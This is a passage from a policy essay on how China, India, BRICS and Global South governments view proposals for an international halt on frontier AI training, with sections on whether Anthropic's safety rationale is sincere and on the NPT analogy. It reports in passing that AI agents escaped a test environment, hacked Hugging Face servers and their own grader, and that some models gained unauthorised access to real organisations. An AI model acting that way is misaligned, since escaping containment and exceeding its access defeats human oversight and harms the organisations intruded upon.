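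George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told the Associated Press that the organisation could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China described it as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. She thought it might appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not write. But China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not been very successful, and Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of members before calling this one a success.

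A critic could call this organisation a bloc too, since its 30 founding members make it far smaller than the United Nations. Whether that would be fair depends largely on whether members have a real say in the rules, and Xi did not explain in Shanghai how they would vote or whether the organisation could bind them. He said it would promote both the development and the governance of AI. If China joined a halt, it might use the organisation to help bring in other countries. If China stayed out, the organisation could become a place for countries that refused the halt to cooperate on building AI.

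### Warnings about control, and controls on exports

In November 2026 Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. Parts of it read like an argument for a halt. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that humans did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qing adds that no single country can contain such risks.

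According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. On 27 November Qiushi's editors also published an extract online, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which includes the passage on human survival, so the warning was evidently deliberate.

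Qing's remedies fall far short of a halt, though. Qing wants governments to draw red lines for safety, but does not say where. Qing also wants them to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and says no country should press a single model of regulation on others. Because the powers distrust each other, Qing would have them start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, before moving on to harder ones. Advocates of a halt would start with the hardest subject, because they think there may be little time.

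Qing also blames that distrust on "individual countries" that impose round after round of export controls and bypass the United Nations to form small clubs. Qing cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, and argues that this uneven start makes it hard for developing countries to get a meaningful seat or weight in negotiations. Qing's essay shows that a writer can fear superintelligence and still accept most of the cartel charge.

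An earlier commentary on Qiushi's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (Zhong, 2026), came closer to ruling out a halt. It discusses OpenAI's disclosure in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong treats this as proof that loss of control is a real danger and criticises the United States for paying too little attention to safety. But Zhong writes that the right response is by no means to refuse to develop and use AI, and that countries should instead govern it faster as they develop it.

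On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that developers have already made public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

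These exemptions make the draft milder than a general ban, and China is controlling technology from its own developers. Even so, Beijing would be deciding alone which foreigners may have certain AI technologies, partly for safety reasons. That is hard to reconcile with an objection in principle to any unilateral barrier. In July, when such controls were only rumoured, Arcesati wondered whether the motive was concern about misaligned AI or fear of losing know-how. The ministry's stated aim does not settle the question, and Chinese critics are likewise unconvinced by the stated aim of the American controls.

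### A halt as such, or a halt on American terms

Chinese officials have left little doubt that they would reject a halt on American terms. If the United States and its allies designed a halt outside the United Nations and kept their chip controls on China, it would have nearly every feature that Xi, the foreign ministry and the state press have complained about. China would give up the chance to catch up while its rivals kept the means to pull ahead again.

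The evidence that Beijing rejects every halt is weaker. Zhong's commentary comes closest to a refusal, but it has far less authority than a speech by Xi. It also argues against giving up AI altogether, whereas MIRI's draft would allow most uses of existing AI and a good deal of new research. Guo could easily have rejected even a slowdown on 15 September but did not. Still, no statement from Xi, the foreign ministry or Qiushi endorses a halt, and their support for rapid growth and open source suggests that Beijing would be reluctant to accept one even on equal terms.

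It is unclear what Beijing would want in return. An end to the chip controls seems the most likely demand, because officials raise them so often, but none has offered to limit training in exchange. Qing's red lines could in theory include a training ceiling, or they could only prohibit particular misuses. The Chinese statements also don't mention foreign inspectors. Any verified halt would need them, and a government so concerned about sovereignty might find them harder to accept than the ceiling itself.

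An American offer of a joint halt would also test China's claim to speak for countries less advanced in AI. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world gets harder to sustain as its economic power grows. If China took a founding seat and a veto, it would no longer be in the position it now complains about. Countries without a seat could then direct Mao Ning's sentence about major countries owning AI at Beijing as well as Washington.

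## What India, the BRICS countries and other non-leading states say

Most governments outside the United States and China have no frontier AI to protect and could not expect to be founding members of a halt coalition. Some mainly want cheap and useful AI, others want to help write the rules, and South Africa's president has asked for safeguards that tighten as models improve.

Non-leading states are also in a different position from China, even when they sign the same documents. Chatham House, a London think tank, puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese investment at $98 billion in 2025, and says the two countries together outspend the rest of the world. Most developing countries have no frontier AI developers and depend on technology from one of the two. A halt would stop China in a race it might win, while India or Nigeria would lose the option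 of entering it later. That loss is harder to value and easier for the coalition's founders to overlook.

### The New Delhi declaration

BRICS is a group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and its newer members include Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026 and adopted a joint declaration on the first day. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports their view that AI "presents immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. According to the Chinese summary in People's Daily, they also called the use of AI vital to a fair and prosperous future, especially for the Global South, and praised Shanghai's World AI Conference.

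That summary mentions no AI safety measures, but the text included some. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, lists safety and security among the leaders' aims, alongside access, international cooperation and digital skills. MK complains that the leaders recognised the risks of AI but "offered no restraint on frontier development".

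The omission is weaker evidence of opposition than it looks. *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (The Pioneer, 2026) explains that BRICS decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. The negotiators were also trying to reconcile Iran and the United Arab Emirates over the conflict in West Asia. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on the day the leaders adopted the declaration, which left them no time to draft a reply. But they had known since July that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, so MK's criticism is partly fair.

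Other passages in the declaration bear more directly on a halt coalition. The leaders want "greater and more meaningful participation" for developing countries in global decisions, according to the English text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). They also condemn unilateral sanctions that breach international law and blame them for deepening the digital divide, as People's Daily reports. A coalition that cut off chip sales to outsiders would face this objection, although its founders could reply that a treaty made the cut-off lawful. The leaders also asked for a stronger arms control and non-proliferation system, so they evidently accept restraint on some dangerous technologies.

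The BRICS countries had come closer to rejecting a training limit in July 2025, when they issued a separate statement on AI governance at their summit in Brazil. One of its principles, as D'Auria summarises it for Brazil's BRICS presidency, is that every country, whatever its stage of development, has the right to benefit from AI, develop it and use it. The leaders stressed the statement's importance in the summit's main declaration (BRICS, 2025). They also wanted AI governance to reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries, according to Daily News Egypt's *BRICS summit declaration pushes for reformed multilateralism, greater Global South role*. A government could cite the right to develop AI when refusing a training ceiling, though that right need not extend to the most dangerous kind of AI.

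The countries behind the shared texts are also more divided than the texts suggest. India and the United Arab Emirates have signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on sensitive technology, while Russia has joined China's new AI organisation in Shanghai.

### India's wish to write the rules

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the New Delhi summit that the Global South sits "in the back row of decision making" and should become a "rule shaper". According to The Pioneer, he called for equal participation in setting international rules for AI, cyberspace, outer space and biotechnology. He also proposed a ten-point plan to reform global governance, which he wants BRICS to finish before its next summit.

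Modi objects to the procedure, as does India in much of its objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has never signed. A ceiling on AI training that applied equally to every country would not satisfy him if Washington and Beijing had written it by themselves. India might accept the same ceiling if it had helped to write it, but Modi's call for equal participation does not indicate which rules he would support.

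India had already tried to lead on AI in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit. Participants adopted voluntary principles and agreed that the benefits of AI should reach all of humanity, according to the state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026). That report counts 88 countries and international organisations endorsing the declaration, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* counts more than 90. According to MK, by mid-September the Modi government had still not publicly argued that some technical progress might need to slow down.

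CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports that analysts see wider adoption of AI, and dealing with its consequences, as the more immediate concern for India because it is not yet pushing the frontier. The Indian government may see its interests differently.

The analysts' point is reasonable, but it doesn't mean a halt would do India little harm. An Indian company training a large model for Hindi and Tamil could reach MIRI's low ceiling while still far from the frontier, though the highest ceiling proposed would hardly affect it.

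### A pause on Indian terms

MK goes further than Modi or the analysts and wants India to seek a pause. The column allows some scepticism about predictions of extinction and relies more on incidents that had already happened. After OpenAI's models escaped, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. MK argues that governments should not base policy on one researcher's worst-case forecast, but should not wait for the worst case to happen before acting.

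MK wants the pause to be temporary and verifiable. Independent evaluators would work inside the frontier companies, with access to training systems, safety practices and incident reports. Governments would agree on capability levels that trigger more testing or a temporary halt. India would open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on an agreement that provides for outside inspectors and a fixed review date.

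Xi had used the summit to propose that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. MK warns that a pause must not help American and Chinese companies keep their lead. It argues that India must combine restraint with wider access to AI, publicly funded computing and systems for local languages, because otherwise a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". MK makes part of the cartel charge while supporting the kind of policy the charge is usually aimed at.

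MK's choice of trigger would soften the charge. Capability thresholds would bind whoever reached them first, which at present means the leaders. Followers could keep training until they reached the thresholds too, whereas MIRI's ceiling would stop them short of the leaders. But a model's abilities are hard to predict, so a company could cross MK's threshold before any evaluator knew. Followers would also need to be able to buy enough chips to benefit from MK's approach.

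### Ramaphosa's proposal

Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, spoke at the summit on 13 September, the day after the leaders adopted their declaration. He proposed that BRICS establish an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, backed by principles of human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents and "progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases", according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). He also wanted investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies, which broadly means the ability to run and build AI without depending on foreigners.

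Ramaphosa argued for oversight on the grounds that it is standard practice in other industries that affect human safety, as Metelerkamp (2026) reports in *Ramaphosa urges caution on AI advancements, echoing developers*. A government could accept this reason without fearing superintelligence or taking any view on extinction.

Ramaphosa did not propose a halt or set a point at which a developer must stop, though safeguards that keep getting stronger might eventually require one to. His proposal would be more useful to governments that want their own evidence. Chatham House notes that regulators mostly lack the computing resources to test frontier models independently and rely on what developers report or voluntarily let them see. South Africa could hardly afford to do such testing alone, but a group of states could share the cost.

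A BRICS mechanism would have a serious gap, though, because its evaluators might learn a good deal about Chinese models but little about American ones. China is a member and could choose to open its developers' models to inspection, but the United States is not a member, and American companies would have no duty to cooperate.

### Other governments

At the 2025 BRICS summit, which he hosted, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for a "fair, inclusive, and equitable" model of governance for new technologies, according to D'Auria. Indonesia joined BRICS that year. Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Nigeria, Uganda, Bolivia and Cuba became partner countries, a looser status that does not in itself commit them to the members' views on AI. In May 2026 the group's foreign ministers stressed cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines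 major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, describe the African Union's Continental AI Strategy as a plan to build local skills, cooperate across the region and depend less on foreign technology companies. Some African governments have also made rules about data, such as Nigeria's requirement that companies store certain data inside the country.

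Chatham House finds that many governments in the Global South put access to infrastructure, training data and computing ahead of regulation. It adds that middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they worry about their access to frontier technology. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) says developing countries hope AI will let them skip whole stages of technological development.

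These statements concern access, fairness and data. They don't show how Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil would respond to an invitation to join a halt, and a government might well answer differently once it saw the terms. MK addresses a pause directly but doesn't speak for any government, and neither do the scholars who have developed the most general arguments about how AI and its rules would affect poorer countries.

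### AI rules as a colonial pattern

Effoduh and Mudeyi belong to Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school of legal scholars who argue that international law is presented as neutral but sustains the hierarchies that colonial rule created. In AI, Effoduh and Mudeyi argue, a few rich countries own the models and infrastructure and also write the rules, while Africans supply data and cheap labour, such as the Kenyan workers who review disturbing material to train AI systems. They cite the OECD's AI principles and the European Union's AI Act, and compare African states that adopt such norms to colonies that received a foreign legal code.

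Effoduh and Mudeyi do not discuss a halt, but their argument easily applies to one. A single training ceiling for every country would be formally neutral but would protect the leaders' existing models from competition. Effoduh and Mudeyi also object that the dominant models rely on English and on Western assumptions. A halt could keep those models dominant for decades, although MIRI's draft would let anyone train small models for local languages without permission.

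Effoduh and Mudeyi write that AI rules are drafted in "boardrooms in Brussels, Washington, and Beijing", and that the only countries from the Global South with any part in the drafting are economic powers. By that reasoning, India winning a seat would not necessarily answer this critique, because a council of the United States, China and India would still leave out Kenya.

The historical pattern is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a particular rule is unjust. The examples are also weaker than the theory. Europeans wrote the AI Act for Europe, and Chatham House reports that other countries have so far not followed it as many expected they would, so African states have had more freedom to ignore it than Effoduh and Mudeyi suggest. They would have much less freedom to ignore a halt whose founders controlled the supply of chips, so the critique fits a halt coalition better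 than the rules Effoduh and Mudeyi discuss.

### The case that AI itself is the threat

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that poorer countries have particular reasons to fear AI systems that can do economically valuable work at or above human level. Their definition of the Global South excludes China, which they describe as one of the places likely to gain from such systems.

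Their economic argument is that AI reduces demand for the cheap labour many poorer countries have used to attract factories and offices. Firms in rich countries might first automate the telemarketing and IT services they now buy from abroad, and later use robots to bring manufacturing home. The poorer countries would lose export income, while countries with better infrastructure and more skilled workers would capture most of the gains.

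Abungu and colleagues add that AI could make armed conflicts more destructive, help authoritarian governments stay in power, expose people to manipulation and further marginalise local cultures. They point to Myanmar, where internet access rose from under 1 per cent of the population in 2011 to roughly 44 per cent in 2020, and where people then used online platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence. They also warn that developers have no foolproof way to keep the most advanced models in line with human values, and that a failure could cause great loss of life, possibly human extinction.

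This challenges the cartel charge's assumption that poorer countries would gain ground if the leaders let them compete. Abungu and colleagues cite research that expects the gap to widen as AI gets more capable. If so, a halt would preserve a smaller gap than the one continued development would produce. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports a similar concern from the United Nations.

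But much of the argument is a forecast, and AI that companies already sell could cause some of the harm. A halt that permitted existing models would still let a European bank replace its call centre in Manila. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike. The case for a halt is therefore strongest for the harms between these extremes, such as the loss of skilled and manual jobs that current systems cannot do.

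Abungu and colleagues urge everyone who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever influence they have over the development of highly capable AI. They do not ask poorer countries to trust the leaders. Effoduh and Mudeyi also want those countries to have more power over AI, but they see exclusion from the technology as a large part of the harm. A government could accept both arguments and conclude, much as MK does, that it should support a pause and insist on better terms.

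### Four demands

When governments ask for access to AI or a fair share in it, they may be asking to use AI, to build it, to share in its profits or to take part in decisions about it. Meeting one of these demands would not necessarily meet the others.

CNA's analysts think India's most urgent demand is to be able to use AI, and a halt along the lines of MIRI's draft would largely allow that. Hospitals and schools could keep running existing models, but they would still depend on the models' owners, most of them American or Chinese, who could raise prices or withdraw the service.

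The demand to build AI conflicts directly with a halt, but how much depends on what a country wants to build. Ramaphosa's "sovereign AI capacity" could mean data centres, trained engineers and modest models for local needs, which a halt could allow under supervision. It could also mean a national rival to the strongest American models, which a low ceiling would forbid. The foreign ministers' phrase about making AI resources more accessible could likewise refer to finished AI tools or to the chips needed to train new ones.

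Access to AI does not guarantee a share in its profits. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026), a meeting of national science academies, warned that a few countries and firms hold most AI capability. A halt would not change that. Even if every farmer in Kenya had a free chatbot, the company that made it might keep all the income it earned elsewhere, including some from a model trained on Kenyan data. Effoduh and Mudeyi want African countries to control the economic benefits of their data, which would require licence fees, taxes or some form of shared ownership.

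Modi demands a part in the decisions. Even the most generous offer of tools and money might not satisfy that demand, because whoever made the offer could later change it. The demand is also compatible with a halt, since a government with a real vote might choose one.

The cartel charge comes most naturally from governments that want to build AI or help decide its rules. Governments that mainly want to use AI have less reason to care who stays ahead, as long as the service is good and the supply secure. The coalition's founders would probably offer access first, because they could grant it without giving up their lead or their veto.

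## Is the safety reason sincere, and does that matter?

Critics who say that talk of safety hides a wish to stay ahead point to the heads of American AI companies, since no American government has proposed a halt. They point above all to Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models. Amodei proposes a slowdown and has mostly opposed a halt. His case is still relevant to a halt coalition because he has explained at length how he weighs safety against the American lead, and outsiders can estimate what his company has given up.

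### What Amodei proposed

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its own successors, and progress had sped up drastically. The second was that OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

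He proposed to gain that time in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. American companies would probably need targeted exemptions from antitrust law.
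3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not insist on this order, but if governments followed it, China would join last, after the democracies had settled the standards among themselves, which raises the procedural complaint again.

### The lead as a limit

Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian states, above all China, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears over misuse* (2026). He wanted the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips" or chipmaking machines to China,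 and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Amodei would have democracies be only as cautious as the American lead allowed, and he would use chip controls to stop China from closing the gap. His company, Anthropic, had been blunter in May, when it wrote in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". It prefers a future in which democracies set the rules and norms for AI. Chinese critics accuse American companies of wanting to lock in an advantage and write the rules, and Anthropic openly said that it wanted both.

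Anthropic's reasons are political, and it states them openly. It argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers, which limits repression, and that powerful AI could replace those enforcers. It also argues that the Chinese military could turn a new model's abilities into weapons within weeks. A close race would tempt companies on both sides to skip safety tests, and the company notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It expects democracies to get better terms from China if they negotiate from far ahead. Amodei wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*).

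Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of doing so more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a better model does not bring military domination without factories, energy, minerals and trained soldiers. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them.

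In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin compares an openly domineering plan for American AI supremacy with a gentler one, in which careful companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. He objects that in practice both come down to the belief that "we are the good guys" and should therefore develop advanced AI first. A government in New Delhi or Brasília might well agree with him, since it has no vote in American elections and no seat on Anthropic's board.

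A more charitable reading is that chip controls give democracies more time to be cautious. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If democracies may slow down only by the length of their lead, they can gain a year at most, and he wants a year or two. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would be enough. On this reading, the position is coherent and compatible with a sincere fear of AI, but it makes the democracies' caution depend on holding China back, so Beijing has little reason to welcome it.

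Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that such a budget could ever be large enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. If he is right, much depends on whether a bigger American lead would make Beijing more or less willing to negotiate. Anthropic expects it would make Beijing more willing. Bauschard cites a warning from 2025 that Chinese leaders who thought the Americans were close to a decisive advantage might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before it was too late.

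### What the companies gave up

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its words, provided that an insincere company would have been unwilling to make them. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to fear AI or to want only good publicity. If nine in ten frightened companies would make some small concession, and six in ten publicity-seekers would too, seeing the concession raises the observer's confidence that the company is sincere from 50 to only 60 per cent. If the company instead stops all frontier work for a year, which perhaps three in ten frightened companies and one in a hundred publicity-seekers would do, that confidence rises to about 97 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why small sacrifices are weak evidence of sincerity when insincere companies would often make them too.

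On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects. Amodei called the delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

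ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent the day it announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and the company had gone public only eleven days earlier, when large swings are common, so the rise does not prove that the delay cost it nothing. Still, the rise makes it hard to present the delay as a sacrifice that shareholders resented.

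The effect on safety looks small too. In the AI Futures Project's model, which forecasts how fast AI will improve, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's research continues while the big training run is on hold. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants legislation to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the same forecasting model to both waits to estimate how far each would postpone superintelligence.

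| Step | Who would take it | Estimated postponement (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Anthropic, already | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new frontier model | Anthropic, as an experiment | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait after each new frontier model | All frontier companies, by law | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; superintelligence: 126 days |

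A repeated wait achieves more than a single late start because it delays the use of each new model in building the next, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of these steps comes near the year or two that Amodei says he wants. The estimates all rest on one forecasting model of a process that nobody has seen before, and Lifland's group campaigns for a much longer slowdown, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

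These figures measure what the world gained from the delay, not what Anthropic lost. A six-week delay could lose a company first place in a tight market and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The commercial loss is better evidence of sincerity, but it is harder to estimate. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is less sure. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

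OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and this cancelled release set the company back by weeks to months. But a company might withdraw a model that deceives its users or exceeds its authority simply because customers would not want it. The decision shows that OpenAI applies some standard, but it shows much less about whether the company fears superintelligence.

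Parrack thinks the United States may lose little or no speed by pacing AI development, since a steadier pace avoids accidents, and that American computing power would let the country slow down and still extend its lead over China. He means this to reassure American officials, but Chinese officials could quote it as proof that the Americans would sacrifice nothing by holding back.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a serious pause by a single company. The company would stop all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. Anthropic has moved some staff but has not stopped the research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Häggström criticizes Amodei for wanting 60 to 90 days from everyone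 but being willing to do only 14 alone. He argues that someone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

That is a strong moral claim but a weak test of belief, because a person could be terrified of AI and still think that stopping alone would let someone less careful take the lead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. A writer at AI Impacts, a research group, finds this excuse weak when the heads of the leading companies use it. The writer notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all call the risk huge, and asks what would prevent a mutual pause if they agreed on one. Antitrust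 law and the Chinese leadership are part of the answer, though the writer does not see why nobody could approach China's leaders.

The best evidence that the safety reason is sincere comes from people who had something to lose by speaking. AsiaOne reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Coxon was accusing former colleagues of recklessness and so had little reason to make up a fear they didn't have.

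### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay a public share sale, which later raised $81 billion. Karpf says that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei will revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for his embedded evaluators, but Karpf argues that supervisors work only because the government requires them and they can impose heavy fines. He expects that an evaluator whom the company admits voluntarily, and who earns a fraction of what the engineers at the next desk earn, will sooner or later apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before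 the energy company collapsed in fraud.

Amodei has since answered part of this objection. In his November essay, he calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a government power to block dangerous models. He would also leave American states free to go further than federal law. The rest of Karpf's objection is harder to answer, because a company that is ahead can propose laws it already obeys. Anthropic had evaluators before it asked Congress to require them of everyone. A company trying to set a good example would do the same, so an observer cannot determine the motive from the conduct alone.

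Amodei has revised his position, as Karpf predicted, but not in the direction Karpf feared. On 30 November Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He doubted that such an agreement would last, and preferred national rules, chip controls and limits on copying models, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports. His condition is close to the founding pair in MIRI's draft. He can also expect that nobody will meet it soon, so accepting it commits him to little for now.

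### What a motive is evidence of

A dentist who earns money from fillings can still be right that a tooth is decaying, so the patient should look at the X-ray or ask a dentist who won't be doing the work. Claims about the danger of AI can be checked in similar ways. There is a record of incidents, several of which embarrassed the companies involved, and there are assessments from people with no frontier company to protect. Häggström and Lifland, for example, think the danger is greater than Amodei does and want him to do more. If Amodei were inflating the danger for profit, it would be odd for so many of his critics to accuse him of understating it.

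A selfish motive does not refute the safety reason. But Amodei's two reasons support different policies. The danger that AI escapes control is a reason for everyone to stop, Americans included, while the danger of Chinese power is a reason for the United States to stay ahead. Someone can fully accept the first and reject the second, and Amodei's sincerity about the first does not justify the inequality that follows from the second. Much of his argument for chip controls also assumes a race. If inspectors had verified that nobody was training past the ceiling, the United States would no longer need a lead to have time for caution, and the remaining reason would be fear of what China might do with existing AI.

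Motive matters most where outsiders cannot check a claim or a rule leaves room for judgement. AI companies hold much of the evidence about the pace of AI research, so governments elsewhere have to decide how far to trust the people who report it. MIRI's draft treaty would also leave many decisions to its founders, such as whether to allow a training run above the ceiling or a sale of chipmaking machines. A founder who cared only about extinction and a founder who also wanted to stay ahead might sign the same treaty but decide these matters differently. The second would find good safety reasons to refuse to sell a machine to a rival and to allow a training run above the ceiling at home, and might sincerely believe them.

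Amodei's ceiling on the slowdown is better evidence than any guess about his private feelings, because it shows which aim he would put first if safety and the lead conflicted, at least while there is no agreement with China. A government deciding whether to join a halt would want to know whether the founders rank the two in the same order, and it could learn more from the treaty than from their speeches. The founders' motives matter much less if the treaty sets a fixed number that inspectors can verify than if it lets the founders refuse a sale "for safety".

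## The nuclear bargain and its critics

A government deciding whether to trust the founders of a halt could look at how the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) turned out. Under that bargain, a few states already had nuclear weapons and most of the others agreed to do without them. The treaty took effect in 1970, so there is more than half a century of evidence about how well both sides kept their promises.

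### The terms

Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. Five of the treaty's eleven articles contain most of this exchange. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, has the full text on its page of the same name.

Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, receive them or seek help in making them. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them to anyone or help non-nuclear states get them. Neither article limits how many weapons the nuclear states may build for themselves.

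Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and members promise to help one another with equipment, materials and knowledge. The right applies only to activities that respect Articles I and II, and international inspectors check compliance in the states without nuclear weapons. In Article VI every member promises "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline and no penalty for failing to agree.

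Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Because the cutoff date has passed, no other state can qualify. India exploded a device in 1974, but under the treaty it is still a non-nuclear-weapon state and could join only by giving up its weapons. France and China belonged to the privileged group from the beginning, although neither joined the treaty until 1992.

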